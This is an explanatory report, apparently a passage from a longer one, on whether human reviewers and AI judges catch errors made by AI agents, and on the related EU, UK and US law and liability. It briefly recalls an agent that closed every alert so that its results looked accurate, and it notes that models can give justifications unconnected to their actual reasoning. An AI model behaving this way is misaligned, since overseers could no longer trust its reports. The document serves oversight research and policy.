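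*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o, since superseded, marked answers written by language models. Although it was given the correct legal analysis, it scored the answers higher than the examining committee did and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee found, which a law firm would need its checker to catch.

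In finance, three professionals reviewed a tenth of the AI-marked cases in 21 tasks for *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), which reports agreement of 0.64 to 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Fin-RATE* (2026), which uses questions about company filings, reports agreement of about 89 to 90 per cent between people and a panel of AI judges, but the researchers had weighted the judges to maximise agreement with human scores. Agreement was lower for investment advice. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), AI judges and 15 people, five of them finance professionals, preferred the same response in 78.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

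Even high agreement is weak evidence that a checker catches errors, because a checker that passes everything will look accurate when errors are rare, like the agent that closed every alert. An organisation therefore has to measure the checker's miss rate separately.

### Relying on the checker's verdict

A reviewer who sees "passed" beside a draft may read it less carefully. No experiment appears to have tested this, and the nearest evidence is mixed. The green ticks in the web-browsing study may have encouraged misplaced confidence, while the coloured ratings in the later ChatGPT trial may have helped doctors.

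Hiding a "pass" until the human reviewer has decided is probably safer, while a flag should be shown with its specific reason and source, such as a kidney test that conflicts with the dose. The system should also be able to report doubt, although *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) says it is unclear whether AI judges can recognise when they lack a sufficient basis for a judgement. When several judges disagree, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* recommends sending the case to an expert instead of averaging the scores. Agreement is weaker evidence that a case is safe, because the judges may all have made the same mistake.

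### Sampling what the checker passed

People can find the errors a checker misses by reading a random sample of the outputs it passed. Suppose the bank's agent proposes to close 1,000 alerts a day, 20 of them wrongly, and its investigators have time to review 350. A checker that flags 80 per cent of the errors and 5 per cent of the correct closures will flag 65 alerts, of which 16 are errors. That leaves the investigators time to read 285 of the 935 alerts it passed.

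Over 20 working days, they would read 5,700 passed alerts containing about 24 errors. If they catch 80 per cent, they find about 20. Dividing by that detection rate and scaling up to all 18,700 passed alerts gives an estimate of 80 missed errors. The checker flagged 320 errors in the same period, so it missed an estimated 80 out of 400 errors, or 20 per cent.

This estimate is too low if the investigators tend to miss the same errors as the checker. If they catch only 40 per cent of the errors that the checker missed, they find about 10, and the same calculation gives a miss rate for the checker of about 11 per cent. The bank can reduce this problem by measuring how often the investigators catch seeded errors that the checker has already passed. Investigators should also not know which alerts in their queue the checker passed, or they may treat the sample as a formality.

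### Whether AI checking solves the problem or moves it

Bousetouane (2026) argues in *ProofAgent Harness* that human review is too slow, expensive and inconsistent to be the main way of evaluating agents, so the first layer must be automated, while experts design the tests and examine sensitive cases. Bousetouane works for the company behind the testing system described, and the paper covers testing before an agent goes into use. The bank example still supports the argument about volume, because a checker can examine all 1,000 alerts when the investigators can read only 350. The software company that doubled its output also greatly expanded automated review, which is evidence of demand for AI checking but doesn't show how well it works.

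Naito objects that a checker that can make mistakes must be verified. If a person approves an output because an unverified checker passed it, they are certifying something nobody has reviewed. The evidence of shared mistakes supports this objection, as does *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which reports that most evaluation systems either treat AI judges' verdicts as the truth or correct them only roughly.

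However, verifying a checker takes much less work than verifying every output, because one estimate of its miss rate can cover thousands of cases. Naito's objection is therefore strongest against organisations that install a checker and never sample what it passes. Like an agent's own record, the estimate no longer holds when the system or its cases change, and it is a poor guide to rare, catastrophic errors. A clinic should therefore still have software that uses an interaction table to block potentially fatal drug combinations, regardless of the second model's output.

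## Legal duties to review and liability for missed errors

Laws partly determine how much human review an agent's work gets in clinics, banks and law firms. Several require a person to review certain automated outputs, and some describe what that person must know and be able to do. They contain much less about whether the review catches errors.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for *high-risk* systems, which could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Article 14 covers how the provider, usually the developer, must design such a system. Article 26 covers the duties of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

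The European Commission's *Article 14* requires an AI system to be designed so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. For example, a loan officer might need to know that a credit score is unreliable for recent immigrants, and be able to approve a loan despite a low score.

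The provider has to make good oversight possible, which is easier than ensuring that it happens. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard, since in the ChatGPT trial flawed suggestions misled doctors who had spent 20 hours learning about AI. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how long its loan officers have to review each application.

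Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Necessary support could reasonably include enough time, but the article sets no minimum time or maximum caseload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks and insurers satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

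### Which uses count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of which systems are high-risk. These are the closest to health care and finance:

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring applicants for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Prioritising patients in an emergency department | Yes |
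| Recommending whether someone qualifies for public health benefits | Yes |
| Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid | Not under the insurance category |
| Summarising medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits | Exempt if the official must review the relevant information in the reports |

The fifth row is surprising because a wrongly refused claim can do as much harm as a wrongly priced policy. A private insurer in Europe could apparently use software like Cigna's without the software counting as high-risk under this category.

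The exemption in the last row relies on the official checking the original reports. But in the studies of approval screens, people often accepted an agent's own account of its work, so an official with a long queue may well read only the summary.

The Act's high-risk list exempts fraud detection from the credit-scoring category and does not include a bank's triage of money-laundering alerts. It covers AI that helps judges interpret the law, but not an agent that drafts briefs for a law firm. Software that counts as a medical device can be high-risk by a separate route, which would probably apply to a prescription-renewal agent. According to William Fry, a law firm, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its intended functions is, so a bank cannot avoid the rules by adding credit scoring to a general-purpose agent.

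These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Cooley reports that this amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association, says the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices.

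### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

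A bank might therefore try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each automated refusal. The EU Court of Justice made a related tactic harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said the lenders made the actual decisions.

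The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling relied on a finding that low scores led to refusal "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

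The ruling concerned a score from an outside company, so it does not directly settle cases where a bank's employee reviews the bank's own agent. But its reasoning suggests that adding an employee who almost always follows the agent would not make the decision human. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 similarly requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

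As in the Utah pilot, a high agreement rate can't settle the question by itself. A court would also need to know what information the employee saw, how long they spent reviewing it and whether they had the power to decide differently.

### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as fully automated unless a person played a meaningful part in it, so a token review is not enough. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, anyone assessing whether the person's part was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the public sector, advises that review must be timely, meaningful and competent.

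The new test is clearer than the GDPR's wording, but failing it usually has milder consequences. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with exceptions to general permission with safeguards. A British lender whose reviewers merely click "approve" can therefore often continue legally if it tells applicants about the automated decision and lets them contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, including health data, so a clinic has less freedom than a lender.

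The rules took effect on 5 February 2026, but what counts as "meaningful" is still unsettled. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, began consulting on guidance in March. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for further legislation defining the term. A useful definition would cover the reviewer's time, access to evidence and formal authority.

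### American laws on insurers' denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific about what the reviewer must read. When a health insurer decides whether treatment is medically necessary, AI may not deny, delay or modify the care. A physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must decide, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Signing a batch of denials without opening the files, as ProPublica described at Cigna, would be hard to reconcile with this duty.

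Other states have since adopted similar laws. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgement. Texas bars companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Maryland and Nebraska have also restricted the use of AI in denials.

These laws mostly leave insurers free to approve treatment automatically. That makes sense because an insurer profits from refusals, and a wrong approval usually costs it money without depriving a patient of care. The same rule would not suit prescriptions, where a wrong approval can poison someone. Federal law largely shields health plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance laws, and these plans cover most Americans insured through work.

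An insurer can technically comply by giving each physician a few hundred files a day and recording that the physician opened them. None of these laws sets a minimum reading time or requires insurers to measure how many wrong denials their physicians catch. Regulators would need the system's time records to detect such cursory reviews.

### When the FDA leaves software alone

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also considers whether a clinician can check the software's work. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, it must make its recommendations to health professionals, and it must let them independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not have to rely primarily on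 the recommendation itself.

The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains how software can meet the last condition. It recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, inputs, logic and underlying data, and of any relevant patient information that is missing. Software for urgent decisions is likely to fail the condition because the clinician may have no time for review. The revision relaxed an earlier restriction on software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

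This is a sensible way to distinguish a reference tool from a machine that makes the decision, but it concerns only what a clinician is able to review, and a clinician may never look at the evidence on the screen. A language model can also write a convincing justification that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

When an agent sends a renewal straight to a pharmacy, no clinician can review the basis for it beforehand, so it is hard to see how the agent could qualify for this exemption. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026), which examines the FDA's role in Utah's pilot, quotes Doctronic's description of an assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process" of a licensed physician. That description makes it difficult to present the system as mere support. The Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah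 AI prescription pilot* reports another concern, that federal law on misbranded drugs requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe them. Utah's power to suspend its own rules for Doctronic does not extend to federal law.

### Who pays for one missed error

Suppose an agent drafts a renewal for a blood thinner that doesn't account for the patient's failing kidneys. A physician approves it, and the patient has a serious bleed. The patient could bring a claim against the physician, the clinic, the developer or all three.

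#### The reviewer

To win a negligence claim against the physician, the patient would normally have to prove that a reasonably careful physician would have acted differently, and that this would have prevented the bleed. Carelessness is fairly easy to argue if a recent kidney test was one click away and the physician approved the draft in three seconds, but much harder if the system did not reveal that the test existed.

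It can also be difficult to prove that careful review would have prevented the harm, and the less effective the review, the harder it may be to hold anyone liable for skipping it. If careful review catches 80 per cent of errors like the one that harmed the patient, the patient can argue that it would probably have caught that error. If it catches only 40 per cent, roughly the rate for silent defects in the coding study, the physician can reply that the error would probably have been missed anyway. However, courts consider the facts of the case as well as averages, and some American states award partial compensation for a lost chance.

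Courts can sanction a lawyer who signs a brief containing false citations, even without proof that anyone suffered a loss.

#### The organisation

An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work. The clinic might also be negligent itself, for example if it gave each physician 400 renewals a day, bought the agent without testing it or ignored bad audit results.

A company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning applies easily to a bank whose AI agent misinforms a customer.

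Liability can also discourage clinics from measuring how many errors their physicians catch, because a clinic that never tests this has no results to hand over in a lawsuit. If a clinic finds that its physicians catch only 40 per cent of deliberately inserted errors and changes nothing, an injured patient's lawyer may use that result against it.

#### The developer

The patient could argue that the developer was negligent or sold a defective product. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The developer may also argue that it warned physicians to check every draft, but that argument is less convincing if the developer marketed the agent as a way to save physicians from reading.

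The EU has made such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness, and courts may presume some of these points when the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it would help an injured patient but not a customer whose bank sent money to a fraudster.

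Contracts can shift the cost of liability between a developer and its customers. A hospital might negotiate for the developer to cover losses from faulty drafts. A small clinic that accepts standard terms may find that it has agreed to bear those losses itself.

### Liability in the Utah pilot

Utah's pilot is simpler in one respect, because one company, Doctronic, develops the system, runs the service and supplies the reviewing physicians. The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its activities under the pilot. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harmful outcomes it learns of, and protect the state's AI office and licensing division from claims arising from its work.

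Utah agreed not to take enforcement action against Doctronic for authorising prescription renewals without a licence, provided the company follows the agreement. But patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability".

The agreement also protects a provider from professional discipline if the provider relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or other health professionals. A physician who reads and approves a renewal is arguably more than the named prescriber. Read literally, the agreement might therefore give a physician who reviews the case less protection than one who never looks at it. The state may not have intended this, but it should clarify the wording, since it should most want to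 encourage physicians who review cases.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026), Michelle Mello argues that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis" because many patients struggle to get renewals and physicians often do this work unpaid. But she criticises its arrangements for accountability. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she is concerned that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm caused by its products. TechTarget reports that the state's contract leaves the company's accountability for injuries unclear.

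The agreement with the state preserves a patient's right to sue, but Doctronic could still cite the waiver in its terms of service as a defence. Courts in many American states refuse to enforce such waivers for medical care, but it is uncertain whether they would treat this service as medical care. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out liability for AI, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them yet.

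Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). The policy makes it more likely that money will be available for an injured patient, but an insurer can still dispute whether the company is liable. Mello also objected that there was no plan for independent evaluation, a gap the state has since begun to fill.

Some harms may never lead to a claim. Mello points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. If a patient renews online for two years and nobody notices a new illness, it will be difficult to attribute the harm to any particular renewal.

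### The moral crumple zone

Critics argue that requiring a human reviewer can make these problems worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blame falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control, and this *moral crumple zone* protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

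One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft until it stalled. Elish argues that blaming the pilots obscured how automation had shaped their skills and the situation they suddenly had to handle. A physician who approves a thousand drafts a week faces a similar problem if the clinic sets the pace and the developer decides what the screen shows.

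The crumple zone is more convincing as an account of damage to careers and reputations than of who bears the financial loss. The clinic or its insurer will often pay compensation, so a physician may lose little money. But American malpractice payments made on behalf of a physician go into a national database that hospitals check, and a licensing board can discipline the physician separately. A junior employee who missed a fraudulent payment may lose their job.

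Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are largely unable to perform the oversight that such policies expect, so the policies give false reassurance and legitimise algorithms that governments should not use. Dinstein and Kim, writing for the IAPP, also warn that required oversight can create a false sense of security.

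Several of the rules above support Green's concern. The Commission exempts a summarising tool because an official must check the reports, the FDA exempts software whose reasoning a clinician can review, and Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply when a person takes part in the decision. In each case, human review lets an organisation avoid other safeguards, so if the review is nominal, the people affected have neither those safeguards nor a real check.

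### What a named reviewer still provides

Removing the human reviewer would not necessarily help the patient, because a named person with real authority can hear facts that the system never collected, make an exception and explain the outcome. Similarly, if a bank's AI agent freezes the wrong account, the customer needs someone who can unfreeze it. Clearly assigning responsibility also makes it harder for the bank, its supplier and the model's developer to blame one another.

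This defence is strongest for appeals. Someone handling an appeal usually sees far fewer cases than someone approving every output, and the customer has already pointed out what might be wrong. But people can appeal only when they know about a decision and have a reason to object. A refused loan applicant knows about the refusal, but a patient who receives the wrong dose may think everything went well, and nobody appeals when a bank wrongly closes a money-laundering alert. For these errors, a right to appeal is no substitute for effective review beforehand or a good audit afterwards.

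### Requiring evidence that review works

Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification. A regulator could ask something similar of a hospital or bank.

The evidence might include the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch, their daily caseload, and a comparison of the agent's results with and without review. Testing should use realistic workloads, since a physician who catches 90 per cent of errors in a quiet training room may catch far fewer at the end of a shift. Records that someone attended a course or clicked "approve" would not be enough. The agreement rates that Utah requires Doctronic to report would not be enough either, because inattentive physicians can also agree with the agent.

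Such a rule would also remove the advantage organisations now gain by not measuring. It would be a burden, especially for small clinics, which may handle too few cases to estimate a detection rate precisely. Developers could help by testing their review screens across many clinics, so that each clinic would only have to check that its own staff and workload are comparable. Companies might also choose easy errors to get a good result, so an independent body should supply at least some of the test cases.

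Insurers would be a good place to start testing human review, because they review large numbers of coverage requests and regulators already have access to many of their records. In *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review* (2026), Mello and colleagues conclude that governance by insurers and health care providers has not fully ensured responsible use of AI. A state could give an insurer's physicians a sample of requests that independent specialists had already assessed, include some wrongly proposed denials, and publish how many of those the physicians caught.
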